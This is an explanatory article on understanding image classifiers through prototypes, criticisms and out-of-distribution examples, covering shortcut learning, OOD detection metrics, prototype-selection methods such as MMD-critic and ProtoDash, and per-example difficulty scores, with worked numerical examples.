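# Typical and out-of-distribution examples as tools for understanding a classifier

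## What examples can show about a classifier

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. Most image classifiers are neural networks. Their builders collect a training set of labelled pictures and adjust the network's weights until its answers mostly match the labels. Nobody writes down the resulting rule, so anyone who wants to know it has to work it out afterwards. One way is to look at pictures the network treats as typical of a class, pictures it got right only by memorising them, and pictures unlike anything in the training set.

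Take a network that sorts photographs of cats and dogs. A photograph goes in as a grid of pixel values, and each layer computes new numbers from the layer before it. Just before the last layer the photograph has become a vector of, say, 512 numbers. These are its features, also called its embedding. From the features the last layer computes two raw scores, the logits, one for cat (c) and one for dog (d). The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

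p(cat) = exp(c) / (exp(c) + exp(d))

With logits of 3 for cat and 1 for dog, the classifier gives cat a probability of 0.88 and dog 0.12. The inputs for which the two logits are equal form the decision boundary, which separates inputs classified as cat from those classified as dog. Because the two probabilities always sum to 1, the classifier also divides them between cat and dog for a photograph of a teapot, and it could give cat 0.99.

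### Why accuracy is not enough

The usual measure of such a network is its accuracy, the share of new test photographs that it labels correctly. Accuracy can mislead when one class is much more common than the others. In an example from MIT's lecture *Class Imbalance, Outliers, and Distribution Shift*, fraud makes up 0.2% of card transactions, so a classifier that always answers "not fraud" is 99.8% accurate but never detects fraud.

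Even when a collection has equal numbers of cats and dogs, two networks can reach the same accuracy in different ways. Suppose that 98 of every 100 dogs in the collection stand on grass and 98 of every 100 cats sit indoors. A network that checks only for grass will score about 98% on test photographs from the same collection. So will a network that recognizes the animals but misclassifies the blurriest 2% of photographs. But the two networks make different mistakes. The first fails on dogs on sofas and cats on lawns, and a person who looks through those failures will probably suspect within a minute that it relies on grass.

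Researchers call a cue like the grass a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) illustrates it with pictures of stars and moons that a classifier could sort by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or by position in the frame. All three rules work on test data of the same kind. A standard network learned the position rule, though people sort the pictures by shape. Classifiers also learn shortcuts from real photographs. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) reports that classifiers for ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, confidently labelled a bird feeder with no hummingbird as "hummingbird", and did the same with bees on a feeder. Labelling an empty feeder as a hummingbird need not lower the test score. *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) describes a case closer to the cats and dogs,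 in which a classifier labelled a small dog photographed outdoors as a big dog because of the background.

Some shortcuts are subtle statistical dependences rather than objects a viewer could point to. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) describes cat and dog photographs with added colours that had no relation to the label. The classifier still failed when the colours shifted, and the paper attributes the failure to such a dependence. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no unified formal definition of a shortcut, and *Inference Dynamics* (2026) still treats it as possible for a classifier to be highly accurate on familiar data but fail once the correlation changes.

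Looking at examples is an easy way to form suspicions of this kind, but it does not confirm them, because a picture shows all its features together. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) point out in *Natural Example-Based Explainability* that if two similar examples are both red and round, a person may focus on the colour while the model responds to the shape.

### Typical members of a category

The idea that some members represent a category better than others comes from psychology. In *Principles of Categorization*, Eleanor Rosch reviewed experiments in which people agreed overwhelmingly on how good an example each member was, even when they disagreed about the category's boundaries. People might describe a penguin, but not a robin, as "technically a bird."

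In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) looked for the source of these typicality judgements. They had 400 students list the attributes of 120 items, twenty from each of six categories such as furniture and fruit. Each attribute earned one point for every item in the category that had it, and an item's score was the sum over its attributes. Items that had earlier been rated more typical tended to score higher. In the furniture ratings, chair was the most typical item and telephone the least. Typical items also had less in common with other categories. Rosch called talk of "the prototype" of a natural category "a convenient grammatical fiction", a shorthand for degrees of typicality, and she did not take the ratings to establish how the mind sorts things.

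*Context Theory of Classification Learning* (Medin and Schaffer, 1978) presents a rival exemplar theory, in which people compare a new item with stored individual cases and need no summary of the category. The evidence for "bird" is the item's total similarity to the stored birds, divided by its total similarity to everything stored. Similarity multiplies across dimensions, so each mismatch shrinks it. If every mismatch halves it, an item that differs from one stored bird in one respect and from another in three has a total similarity to them of 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625. An item that differs from both in two respects has a total of only 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. A close match and a distant one therefore count for more than two middling ones, which is how the theory explains how people can classify exceptions correctly. The theory fitted the results of four experiments with geometric forms and schematic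 faces better than prototype theories did.

Researchers still disagree about whether people categorise things by comparing them with a prototype or with remembered examples. Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020), in *Capturing human categorization of natural images*, collected more than 500,000 human judgements of small photographs and found that, with features from neural networks, simple prototype models did about as well as exemplar models. In *Successful generalization of conceptual knowledge after training to remember specific events*, a prototype model best fitted 41 of 71 participants and an exemplar model 14. According to *Recency is sufficient for reconciling categorisation and memory*, the theories differ most over exceptions. A prototype model predicts that people will always do badly on an item that looks more like the other category, while an exemplar model allows them to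 learn it. Similarly, when a trained network labels a very odd dog correctly, it may have learned something general about dogs or memorised that dog.

In machine learning, a prototype is usually an actual data point, whereas psychologists often use the word for an average that may not match any member of the category. Bien and Tibshirani (2011), in *Prototype Selection for Interpretable Classification*, wanted a small set of well-chosen samples that "can serve as a summary of the original data set". Every data point should have a prototype of its own class nearby and no prototype of another class nearby. On handwritten digits, their method picked many more 0s than 1s, because people write 0 in more ways, and it avoided 7s that could be mistaken for 1s. Data points that a set of prototypes represents badly are called its criticisms.

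Researchers have not agreed on a single definition of a prototype. Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019), in *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*, called a precise definition an open problem, and there is some reason to think that no one definition could serve every purpose. Qiu, Leong and LaTourrette (2026), in *What Makes a Good Example?*, distinguish three ways a set of examples might be good. For "mammal", the individually most typical members might be dogs and cats, a pair that together represents the whole class might be otters and elephants, and the most diverse pair might be whales and bats. They asked 24 adults to teach someone an invented species whose members varied smoothly between two extremes. When allowed one example, participants chose the midpoint most often, but in only 26.4% of trials, and chose each extreme in 12.5%. When allowed two or three,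 they chose examples well away from the middle, so even the same person's idea of a good example depends on how many they can give.

### Five kinds of unusual photograph

Atypical photographs are more varied than typical ones, and the differences matter because each kind calls for a different response.

A hairless cat labeled "cat" is a rare but correct training example. Deleting it would make the training set tidier, but the network would become worse at recognizing hairless cats. The MIT lecture gives a similar example, an albino animal, and advises against blindly discarding outliers because a specialist may find that they are rare but valid.

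A dim, grainy photograph of a furry shape on a rug may be ambiguous, meaning that careful people disagree about what it shows and relabelling it won't resolve the disagreement. Battleday and colleagues collected about fifty human labels for each photograph in their set, and cats and dogs were among the pairs people confused most.

An example has a label error when its recorded label is wrong under the dataset's own definitions, such as a sharp photograph of a tabby labelled "dog". The label should be corrected. Carlini and colleagues show a real case, a handwritten 9 labelled as a 3.

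A greenish night-vision image of a cat illustrates covariate shift if every training photograph was taken by day. The image looks different from the training photographs, but its class is still "cat". In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes while the relation of label to input, p(y | x), stays the same. A self-driving car trained on the sunny streets of San Francisco faces the same problem when it drives through snow in Boston.

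For a classifier that labels photographs as cats or dogs, a photograph of a fox is an example of semantic shift because it belongs to neither class. The sensible response is to decline to answer.

Night-vision photos of cats and photos of foxes are both out-of-distribution (OOD) because they come from a different distribution than the training data. Daytime photos of cats and dogs are in-distribution (ID). Foxes are near-OOD because they closely resemble the training classes, while teapots, which don't, are far-OOD. These kinds overlap more than the examples suggest. For instance, a grainy photograph can also have the wrong label.

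### Scoring a detector on ten photographs

A detector of unfamiliar inputs scores each input for how familiar it is and accepts those that score above a threshold. Suppose five cats and dogs score 0.99, 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.40, and five foxes and teapots score 0.85, 0.60, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10.

AUROC is the chance that the detector ranks a random positive (here, a cat or dog) above a random negative (a fox or teapot). With five of each, there are 25 pairs. The top three positives each outrank all five negatives, the positive scored 0.80 outranks four, and the positive scored 0.40 outranks three. The detector therefore ranks 22 of the 25 pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

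FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as familiar when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. Accepting four of the five pets would reach only 80%, so the threshold has to drop to 0.40 to accept all five. At that threshold, the detector also accepts two of the five OOD inputs, so FPR@95 is 40%.

A single image can change AUROC and FPR@95 by very different amounts. If the lowest-scoring pet had scored 0.05 instead of 0.40, AUROC would fall from 0.88 to 0.76, but FPR@95 would rise from 40% to 100%, because a threshold low enough to accept that pet would also accept every OOD image. In a test set of thousands, one photograph could not change FPR@95 this much, but the measure would still depend heavily on the ID inputs that look least familiar.

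Both measures also depend on which OOD inputs the tester picked, so a detector's score means little without a description of those inputs. In *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021), a classifier had learned to separate waterbirds from landbirds in photographs where the background partly predicted the type of bird. Average FPR@95 was 37.35% on unrelated images and 74.22% on unfamiliar images that shared the training backgrounds.

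### Describing the data, the model or its response

Suppose someone picks six prototypes of "dog" from the collection, and all six show a dog on grass. What this establishes depends on how that person picked the prototypes.

If the person who chose the six dogs compared photographs by their pixels, the choice did not depend on the network, and the six dogs describe the data: most dogs in the collection stand on grass. Poché and colleagues note that most prototype methods select examples without relying on the model, and that distances between raw inputs reveal little about the model's internal workings. If the person compared the network's features instead, the six dogs describe the network, since they are the dogs it places near the centre of its dog region. Even then, the grass might be incidental. To learn whether grass alone is enough, one has to see how the network classifies a photograph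 of an empty lawn. The collection may not contain such a photograph, so this test may show how the network responds to data it never saw.

Many methods use a network to describe data. Swapping in another network and seeing whether the result holds helps show whether it describes the data or the particular network. Carlini and colleagues rejected one candidate score, the order in which a network learns its training examples, because different architectures gave different orders. They kept scores that stayed much the same across architectures and regarded them as properties of the data. That stability is useful for auditing a dataset, but it hides differences between networks that someone investigating a particular one may want to find.

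Yang, Folke and Shafto (2021), in *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, propose that the explainer first state the fact about the model that the user should learn, then favour examples in proportion to how likely they are to lead the user to it. By this standard, the six dogs on grass could teach the user more about the collection than about the network.

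The table pairs common practical questions with a procedure for each.

| Question | Procedure | What the answer describes |
|---|---|---|
| What do the dogs in this collection look like? | Choose a few prototypes, then look at the criticisms they miss | The data |
| Which photographs are hard to learn? | Give every example a difficulty score and sort | The data, if the order survives a change of network |
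| Is this odd photograph rare, ambiguous or mislabelled? | Compare several scores and ask several people for a label | The data |
| Which labels are wrong? | Rank labels by how strongly models trained without them disagree, then check by hand | The data |
| Why did this cat come out as a dog? | Retrieve the training examples nearest in features, or estimate which ones changed the prediction | The model |
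| Is this input unlike the training set? | Set a threshold on a familiarity score and report AUROC and FPR@95 | The response to unseen data |
| Does the network rely on grass? | Change the background and keep the animal, then do the reverse | The response to unseen data |
| Do the examples help anyone? | Have people predict the network's answers with and without them | The people using the examples |

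## Choosing prototypes and criticisms from a dataset

To choose prototypes of "dog" from a collection of photographs, someone has to decide how to turn each photograph into numbers, how to measure the similarity of two photographs, which rule picks the prototypes, and how many to pick. Each choice depends on the ones before it. Software often has defaults for these choices, so a user can get six prototypes without clearly understanding what they represent.

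### What to compare, and how

One can compare photographs by their raw pixels, by the features of the classifier under study, or by the features of another network. Pixels record colour and layout, so two photographs of the same dog may count as very different if the dog is slightly further left in one of them. Only the classifier's own features give prototypes that describe the classifier. Prototypes chosen using another network's features often look sensible, but they describe the data.

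Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, introduced the MMD-critic method and tried it on ImageNet photographs of two dog breeds. They represented each photograph by 2,048 features from an existing network, and the criticisms included a black-and-white picture, dogs in motion and dogs in costume. Jitkrittum (2017) reproduces these results in slides also titled *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*. The results are useful for understanding ImageNet, but they would be the same whichever classifier one meant to investigate, so they can't show whether a particular classifier has trouble with costumes.

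*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) applied MMD-critic to CIFAR, a collection of very small photographs, and found many planes on white backgrounds among the criticisms. The survey reasonably infers that most CIFAR planes are in the sky. But its caption also calls the sky background "important for the plane", which sounds like a claim about how a classifier recognizes planes, and the criticisms alone don't support that claim.

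A simple way to involve the classifier is to select prototypes using its features. Another, which Poché and colleagues describe, is to select prototypes and criticisms in any representation, run the classifier on them, and see which ones it gets wrong. Some models also provide their own measure of similarity. In a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, two cases are similar if many trees sort them into the same final branch. For each class, the software tool *RFX-Fuse* (2026) uses this measure to choose as a prototype the case whose nearest neighbours include the most members of that class. To find a second prototype, it sets those neighbours aside and repeats the search.

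The similarity measure determines which differences between examples affect the choice of prototypes. For handwritten digits, Bien and Tibshirani used tangent distance, which largely ignores the thickness and tilt of the strokes. With that measure, a bold 7 and a thin 7 are near neighbours, so one prototype can represent both, whereas plain pixel distance might require a prototype for each.

### k-medoids

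K-medoids is the oldest of the common rules. It picks k data points, called medoids, to minimize the total distance from every data point to its nearest medoid. A standard algorithm starts with k data points and keeps swapping a medoid for another data point as long as each swap reduces the total.

If a dataset has four points on a line, at 0, 1, 2 and 10, then 1 and 2 tie as the best single medoid, each with a total distance of 11 to the other points. With two medoids, the best choice is 1 and 10, which reduces the total to 2. The related k-means method uses averages instead of data points, so it would put a single centre at 3.25, where there is no data. Averages of handwritten digits are blurry for the same reason, as Bien and Tibshirani show by printing them next to real examples.

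k-medoids needs no labels. People who want prototypes for each class usually run it on one class at a time, and then it takes no account of where the other classes lie. In a simulation with three overlapping classes, Bien and Tibshirani found that its prototypes gave an erratic boundary between them. The user also has to decide how many prototypes each class gets.

### Set cover

Bien and Tibshirani's own rule draws a ball of fixed radius around each prototype and says that the prototype covers every training point inside. It then minimizes

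(points left uncovered) + (wrong covers) + λ × (number of prototypes)

A point counts as uncovered if no prototype of its own class lies within the radius. A wrong cover is a prototype of another class within the radius of a point, and a point with three of them adds three to the sum. The rule allows both faults, as two kinds of slack, because no set of prototypes can avoid both when a dog and a cat look almost alike. Bien and Tibshirani usually set λ, the penalty for each prototype, to 1 divided by the number of training points, so that it only breaks ties.

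Finding the best set exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. They therefore preferred a greedy algorithm. At each step, it scores each candidate by the number of points of its own class that it would newly cover, minus λ and the number of other-class points in its ball. It adds the candidate with the highest score and stops when no score is positive. For the four points above, with a single class, a radius of 1.5 and λ = 0.25, it picks 1 (which covers three points, for a score of 2.75), then 10 (a score of 0.75), then stops. With a radius of 0.5, it would keep all four. So the user sets the radius, and the number of prototypes follows from it. Exact solutions may be more practical now than in 2011. Vidal and Ferry (2026) report in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that solvers for a broad family of such problems have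 become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s, partly because of better hardware.

The method picks many more 0s than 1s because the radius is fixed, so a more varied class needs more balls to cover it. On 7,291 handwritten digits from the US Postal Service (USPS), the most accurate solution kept 493 of 1,194 zeros but only 7 of 1,005 ones. The first prototype the algorithm picked, a 1, correctly covered 986 images and wrongly covered four. After the first 458 picks, each of the remaining 2,914 prototypes covered nothing new except itself. Readers who want to learn about the data should therefore look at the early prototypes. Bien and Tibshirani print the number of images each prototype covers above its picture.

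### MMD-critic

MMD-critic looks for prototypes that are distributed like the data. It measures similarity with a kernel, a function k that is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The mismatch between data and prototypes is the squared maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD²:

MMD² = (average k between data points) − 2 × (average k between data points and prototypes) + (average k between prototypes)

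The first and last averages include each point paired with itself. The first never changes, so minimizing MMD² amounts to maximizing

J = 2 × (average k between data points and prototypes) − (average k between prototypes)

The first part of J rewards prototypes that resemble the data, and the second penalizes prototypes that resemble each other. The greedy algorithm starts with no prototypes and repeatedly adds the point that gives the highest J.

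Next it looks for criticisms using the witness function, which compares how crowded the data and the prototypes are around a point x:

f(x) = (average k between x and the data points) − (average k between x and the prototypes)

A positive value means the prototypes underrepresent that region, and a negative value means they overrepresent it. MMD-critic picks points with large values of either sign. It also adds a bonus for criticisms that differ from each other. This bonus is the logarithm of the determinant of their kernel matrix, which falls sharply when two criticisms are nearly identical.

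As an example, the dataset is 0, 1, 2 and 10, and the kernel is exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between two points. Points at distance 1 have a similarity of 0.607, 0 and 2 have a similarity of 0.135, and 10 has almost no similarity to the other points. As a single prototype, 1 gives J = 0.107, while 0 and 2 each give −0.129 and 10 gives −0.5, so the first prototype is 1. The witness function is then −0.171 at 0 and 2 and 0.25 at 10, so the criticism is 10.

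If the user allows two prototypes, adding 10 raises J to 0.303, while adding 0 raises it only to 0.185. So 10, previously the worst-represented point in the dataset, becomes the second prototype, although the data have not changed. The criticisms also change. With 1 and 10 as prototypes, the witness function is highest at 0 and 2, two ordinary members of the main group, where it equals 0.132. Whether a photograph is a "prototype" or a "criticism" thus depends partly on how many prototypes the user allows, and a list of criticisms is hard to interpret without the prototypes that go with it.

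J doesn't guarantee that every point has a prototype nearby. In the example, the pair 0 and 2 also scores 0.303, but it leaves 10 without one. The greedy algorithm never evaluates that pair because it has already chosen 1 and can't drop it. With three prototypes, keeping 1 slightly lowers its score, which reaches 0.358, while the best set (0, 2 and 10) reaches 0.384.

Such a greedy search provably gets at least 63% of the best possible score if the score has diminishing returns, meaning that each new prototype adds less the more there are already. Jitkrittum lists conditions that guarantee diminishing returns for J. One is that, for n points, any two different points have a similarity of at most 1/(n³ + 2n² − 2n − 3). With four points that is 1/85, far below the 0.607 in the example. With 1,000 photographs it is about one in a billion. With a kernel that narrow, practically every pair of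 photographs counts as unrelated, so the guarantee is of little use for real data, though the greedy search can still work well without it.

### ProtoDash

MMD-critic counts all its prototypes equally. In the example, 10 is a quarter of the data but half of the prototypes. *ProtoDash* (Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi, 2017) gives each prototype a nonnegative weight and fits the weights to minimize MMD². At each step, it computes each remaining candidate's average similarity to the data minus its weighted similarity to the prototypes already chosen. It adds the candidate with the highest result, then refits all the weights. This difference is the witness function with weighted prototypes, so the next prototype is the point that the current ones most underrepresent.

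On the four points it also picks 1 and then 10, but with weights of 0.553 and 0.25. The weights show that 1 represents more of the data than 10 does. Adding weights weakens the diminishing-returns property and therefore the guarantee, though the guarantee no longer requires a very narrow kernel.

ProtoDash can also choose prototypes from one dataset to represent another. Gurumoorthy and colleagues used this to predict how much a retailer's customers would spend. They trained a model on loyalty-programme members and the regular customers chosen as prototypes of that group, and it predicted spending better than a model trained on all the customers. Of the 100 highest-weighted prototypes, 83 joined the programme the following year. That is a high proportion, since the retailer had about 80 million customers and knew of only 9,878 who had moved from regular to loyalty status the year before.

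### Deciding how many to pick

With MMD-critic and ProtoDash, one can stop adding prototypes when another barely improves the score. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, ProtoDash's gains had become small by about 200 prototypes. *Alike Parts* (2026) describes A-PETE, a method that automates such a rule with a threshold on the relative improvement. Because these rules consider only the score, they may select far more examples than anyone will look at. For datasets of 7 to 31 columns, the paper's own method also takes account of which columns matter most to the model when judging prototypes.

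### Tests without people

Sets of prototypes are hard to rank by quality. The usual test is to use them as a classifier, giving each test image the label of its nearest prototype and counting the mistakes. On the USPS digits, Bien and Tibshirani's best set had an error rate of 2.49%, compared with 3.09% when they kept the whole training set. They caution that 2.49% makes the method look better than it is, because it is the lowest error rate across many radii. Kim and colleagues report that MMD-critic did about as well as k-medoids and set cover on this test, or better, particularly with the first few prototypes.

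The ProtoDash paper tested how well prototypes can represent an unbalanced set. The method picked 200 prototypes from 1,500 MNIST digits to represent test sets in which one digit made up from a tenth to all of the images. When all ten digits were equally common, k-medoids did slightly better than ProtoDash. As one digit became more common, ProtoDash did much better than k-medoids and MMD-critic because it chose more examples of that digit, while the other two kept choosing much the same mixture.

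*SPOT* (Gurumoorthy, Jawanpuria and Mishra, 2021) was more accurate than both ProtoDash and MMD-critic on MNIST, USPS and ImageNet. It uses optimal transport, choosing prototypes so that moving the mass of the data onto them takes the least total effort. When the prototypes come from the dataset they are meant to represent, this is the k-medoids objective. The accuracy is not very surprising, since this objective favors having a prototype close to every data point and the test classifies every point by its closest prototype. SPOT was also faster, taking 55 seconds on ImageNet compared with 711 for MMD-critic and 911 for ProtoDash. An even faster variant, which ranks all candidates at once instead of adding them one by one, picked mostly from the largest class when one digit made up between 20% and 80% of the data. InterpretML's *Prototype Selection* page documents a free implementation of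 SPOT.

This test measures how much the prototypes reveal about the labels, which is not quite what a reader wants from them. Bien and Tibshirani's most accurate set contains 3,372 digits, too many for a reader to look through. A method built for accuracy may also favour different examples from those that would help a reader. *Prototype Selection Using Topological Data Analysis* (2025) defines the task as finding the smallest set that still trains a good classifier, and it chooses examples by tracing the shape of the boundary between classes at several scales. Bien and Tibshirani observe that methods for shrinking a training set tend to keep points near that boundary, whereas theirs keeps points from regions where one class dominates. Points from those regions are usually better for showing someone what dogs look like.

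Nearest-prototype accuracy also does not involve the classifier one wants to understand. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, propose two measures. The first, non-representativeness, is the classifier's average loss on the chosen examples, so it is low if the classifier assigns them with high confidence to the class they are supposed to illustrate. The second, diversity, grows with the distances between the examples. The researchers trained a network on Rotated MNIST, where it reached 92% accuracy, and chose six prototypes per class with each of three methods.

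| Method | Non-representativeness | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| k-medoids | 0.04 | 8.81 |
| MMD-critic | 0.30 | 9.59 |
| ProtoDash | 0.70 | 11.01 |

k-medoids chose digits that the network found easy. All its 4s had thin strokes and an open top, and a reader might conclude that the network requires both. One of MMD-critic's 4s had a closed top, which shows that it doesn't. ProtoDash's prototypes suggested that the network may take some 7s for 2s and some 4s for 5s. By the first measure ProtoDash did worst, but someone looking for the network's mistakes would learn more from its examples. Which method is best therefore depends on whether one wants to see the network's typical cases or its trouble spots. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez intend the measures to narrow down the options before a study with people.

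Criticisms are harder to test than prototypes. *MARGIN* (2017) trained classifiers on criticisms alone, since boundary cases and outliers should make poor training data, and its criticisms led to more errors than MMD-critic's. *Case-based Explainability for Random Forest* (2024) found that its criticisms had higher outlier scores than its prototypes. Both tests assume that a good criticism is an outlier. If being an outlier were enough, an ordinary outlier detector could find criticisms. A reviewer for NIPS 2016, which published MMD-critic, complained that the paper had not compared the method with such a detector.

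The complaint is fair, although the witness function measures something else. A photograph that resembles no other has a witness value of 1 divided by the size of the dataset, which is 0.25 among four points but only 0.0001 among 10,000. Photographs in a group of similar ones without a prototype have much higher values, and such a group is arguably what a reader most needs to see.

### How the methods fail

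The width of the kernel can change which points MMD-critic picks. If the kernel for the four points is exp(−d²/200), ten times as wide, even 2 and 10 have a similarity of 0.73. MMD-critic then picks 2 as its first prototype and 0 as its criticism, with a witness value of −0.085, while 10, the obvious outlier, has a value of only 0.024. If the kernel is very narrow, every point resembles only itself and all four tie. The ProtoDash paper chose the width by cross-validation, trying several widths and checking predictions on held-out data. This works only if there is something to predict. Otherwise, the best option is probably to try several widths and trust the prototypes that recur.

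Duplicates distort the results in two ways. If the dataset holds three copies of 10, MMD-critic picks 10 as its first prototype, because three copies of one photograph count as a dense region. If the dataset instead holds a second copy of 1, the prototype is still 1, but the top criticism is the other copy, with a witness value of −0.357 compared with 0.2 for 10. The method therefore presents an exact copy of its prototype as badly represented. This effect fades as the number of prototypes grows, since each prototype then counts for less. Removing duplicates beforehand avoids both problems, and keeping only positive witness values avoids the second.

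The kernel matrix's memory use also limits the size of the dataset. A full matrix for 50,000 photographs has 2.5 billion entries. Seldon, a company whose software includes the set-cover method, warns about the memory required and uses only 1,000 examples per split in a demonstration.

The most serious failure is a set of prototypes that misses a subgroup. Suppose the dogs form two tight groups, 98% on grass and 2% indoors, with a similarity of 1 within each group and 0 between them. Then MMD² is 2(p − s)², where p is the indoor group's share of the data and s is its share of the prototypes. With m prototypes, giving one to the indoor dogs lowers MMD² only if p is greater than 1/(2m). With six prototypes, the indoor group would need more than 8.3% of the data, so all six prototypes will show dogs on grass. No indoor dog will appear until there are 26 prototypes. Real photographs never form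 such neat groups, but the prototypes still tend to miss small subgroups.

The criticisms may not reveal the gap here, although they are meant to. With every prototype on grass, the witness function is 0.02 for each indoor dog and −0.02 for each outdoor dog, so ranking by absolute size places them all equally. This is another reason to look at the positive values separately.

Set cover has the opposite problem. Its penalty for adding a prototype is tiny, so even a small group usually gets one, unless members of another class are nearby. When Bien and Tibshirani applied it to proteins, the groups left without a prototype were those with too many proteins of the other class within the radius. If the representation depends heavily on the background, indoor dogs could easily be such a group in a collection where most cats are indoors. Choosing prototypes separately for indoor and outdoor dogs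 solves the problem, but it requires already suspecting that the background matters.

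## Scoring every example by how well the data represent it

Six prototypes of "dog" can all show dogs on grass even if some photographs in the collection show dogs indoors. A difficulty score makes such omissions easier to find because it gives every photograph a number, so one can sort all the dogs from typical to atypical and look at any part of the list. Some scores need a single training run and others need dozens.

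### Five scores from 2019

Carlini and colleagues deliberately left "well represented" undefined. They scored examples on five properties one might expect a well-represented example to have, then compared the resulting rankings.

A typical dog should be far from the decision boundary. An adversarial example is an input with a small change that makes the classifier switch its answer, and the first score is the size of the smallest such change:

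adv(x) = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which x + δ gets a different class from x

Here δ is the change to the pixels and ‖δ‖ is its length. Suppose a photograph had only two pixels and the difference between the cat and dog logits were 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5. The distance to the boundary would then be |3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5| / 5, which is 4 for a photograph at (3, 4) and 0.4 for one at (1, 1). Neural networks have no such formula, so a program has to search for δ separately for each photograph, and the smallest change it finds may be larger than the true minimum.

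*ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (Stock and Cisse, 2017) introduced this use of attacks. Stock and Cisse changed each photograph a little at a time and counted the steps until the network misclassified it. Photographs still classified correctly after ten steps served as prototypes, and those misclassified after one step served as criticisms. Counting steps can't separate two photographs that are first misclassified at the same step. Measuring the distance is more accurate, but Carlini and colleagues found it 10 to 100 times slower on average.

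Holdout retraining rests on the idea that a network should treat a typical dog the same whether or not that dog was in its training data. One trains a network on the training set, then continues training it on a separate held-out set, at a lower learning rate, until the loss (the penalty for wrong or unsure answers) stops falling. The score compares the class probabilities before, p, with those after, q:

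ret(x) = the sum over classes of (p − q) × ln(p / q)

If the probability of "dog" falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the score is 0.08, and if it falls to 0.4, the score is 1.30. Scoring takes one training run and one round of further training, however many examples there are. Training the second network from scratch doesn't work because randomness in training makes the rankings unstable.

Two more scores use an ensemble of N networks. Ensemble agreement is the average difference between the probabilities from every pair of networks, and mean confidence is the average of each network's highest probability:

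agr(x) = (1/N²) × the sum over all pairs i, j of JS(fᵢ(x), fⱼ(x))

conf(x) = (1/N) × the sum over i of max fᵢ(x)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical probabilities and grows as they differ. Suppose three networks give one photograph a 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 probability of being a dog, and give another 0.95, 0.90 and 0.10. Mean confidence is 0.90 for the first photograph and 0.92 for the second, because the third network is 90% sure that the second shows a cat. Ensemble agreement separates them, with an average divergence of 0.005 for the first and 0.18 for the second. Both scores require N training runs. For ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues avoided these runs by downloading eleven trained networks.

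The last score uses differential privacy, a guarantee that no single training example changes the resulting network much. Training with this guarantee limits how far each example can move the weights and adds random noise. The network can still learn a pattern that thousands of dog images share, but it usually can't learn the details of one odd dog. A smaller value of the parameter ε means stronger privacy.

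priv(x) = the smallest ε at which the network reliably labels x correctly

"Reliably" means that at least 90% of the networks with weaker guarantees also classify the example correctly. Computing this score requires training a series of networks with different values of ε.

Of the five formulas, only the one for privacy compares the network's answer with the recorded label. If every network confidently classified a tabby mislabelled "dog" as a cat, the image would score as high on mean confidence as a perfect example, so a high score does not guarantee a correct label.

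### How far the five agree

Carlini and colleagues computed the scores for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 (the ten-class version of CIFAR) and ImageNet, and found that the scores were strongly correlated overall. Agreement and confidence had the strongest correlation, as expected, since both are computed from the same kind of ensemble.

The strong correlation between adversarial distance and holdout retraining on the three smaller datasets was more surprising, since the two procedures have little in common. They probably correlate because both measure an example's distance to the decision boundary, the attack by moving the example towards the boundary and retraining by moving the boundary. Holdout retraining can therefore replace adversarial distance where an attack is hard to define, as in translation.

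On ImageNet, adversarial distance correlated most with agreement and confidence instead. The researchers suggest this is because ImageNet is a harder task, so a network's confidence better indicates how close a photograph is to the decision boundary. On MNIST, networks give most digits a probability of at least 0.999, even some with wrong labels, so confidence varies little from one digit to another.

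Even strongly correlated scores can disagree about particular examples, and these disagreements can help explain why an example is unusual. For instance, the classifier is very confident about many handwritten 1s, but they need only a small change to become another digit.

Typical scores also differ between classes. Among the CIFAR-10 photographs that holdout retraining scored as worst represented, cats and dogs were the most common classes, partly because networks confuse the two. Sorting the dogs by themselves is therefore a better way to find unusual dogs than sorting the whole dataset.

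### Scores from a single training run

During training, a network goes through the whole training set many times, and each pass is called an epoch. Recording the network's output on every example during these passes takes little extra computation and provides several more scores.

In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) counted forgetting events, which occur when the network misclassifies an example it classified correctly the last time it was checked. Checking every example after every update would take too long, so they checked each one only when it came up in training. The count is therefore a lower bound. An example the network never learns has no forgetting events, but they sorted it as if it had been forgotten infinitely many times.

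In five training runs, the networks never forgot 91.7% of MNIST digits and 31.3% of CIFAR-10 photographs once they had learned them. Forgetting counts are therefore almost useless for finding the most typical MNIST digits, since most of them tie at zero. A count of one or two also means little, because when the researchers replaced the real updates with shuffled ones, the network forgot examples at most twice, and usually less than once.

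Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, used the probabilities themselves. Their confidence score is the mean probability of the recorded label over the epochs, unlike the mean confidence above, which uses each network's highest probability whatever the label. Variability is the standard deviation of the same probabilities, and correctness is the share of epochs in which the network's answer matches the label. For E epochs with label probabilities p₁ to p_E:

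confidence = (p₁ + … + p_E) / E

variability = √( the sum over epochs of (pₑ − confidence)² / E )

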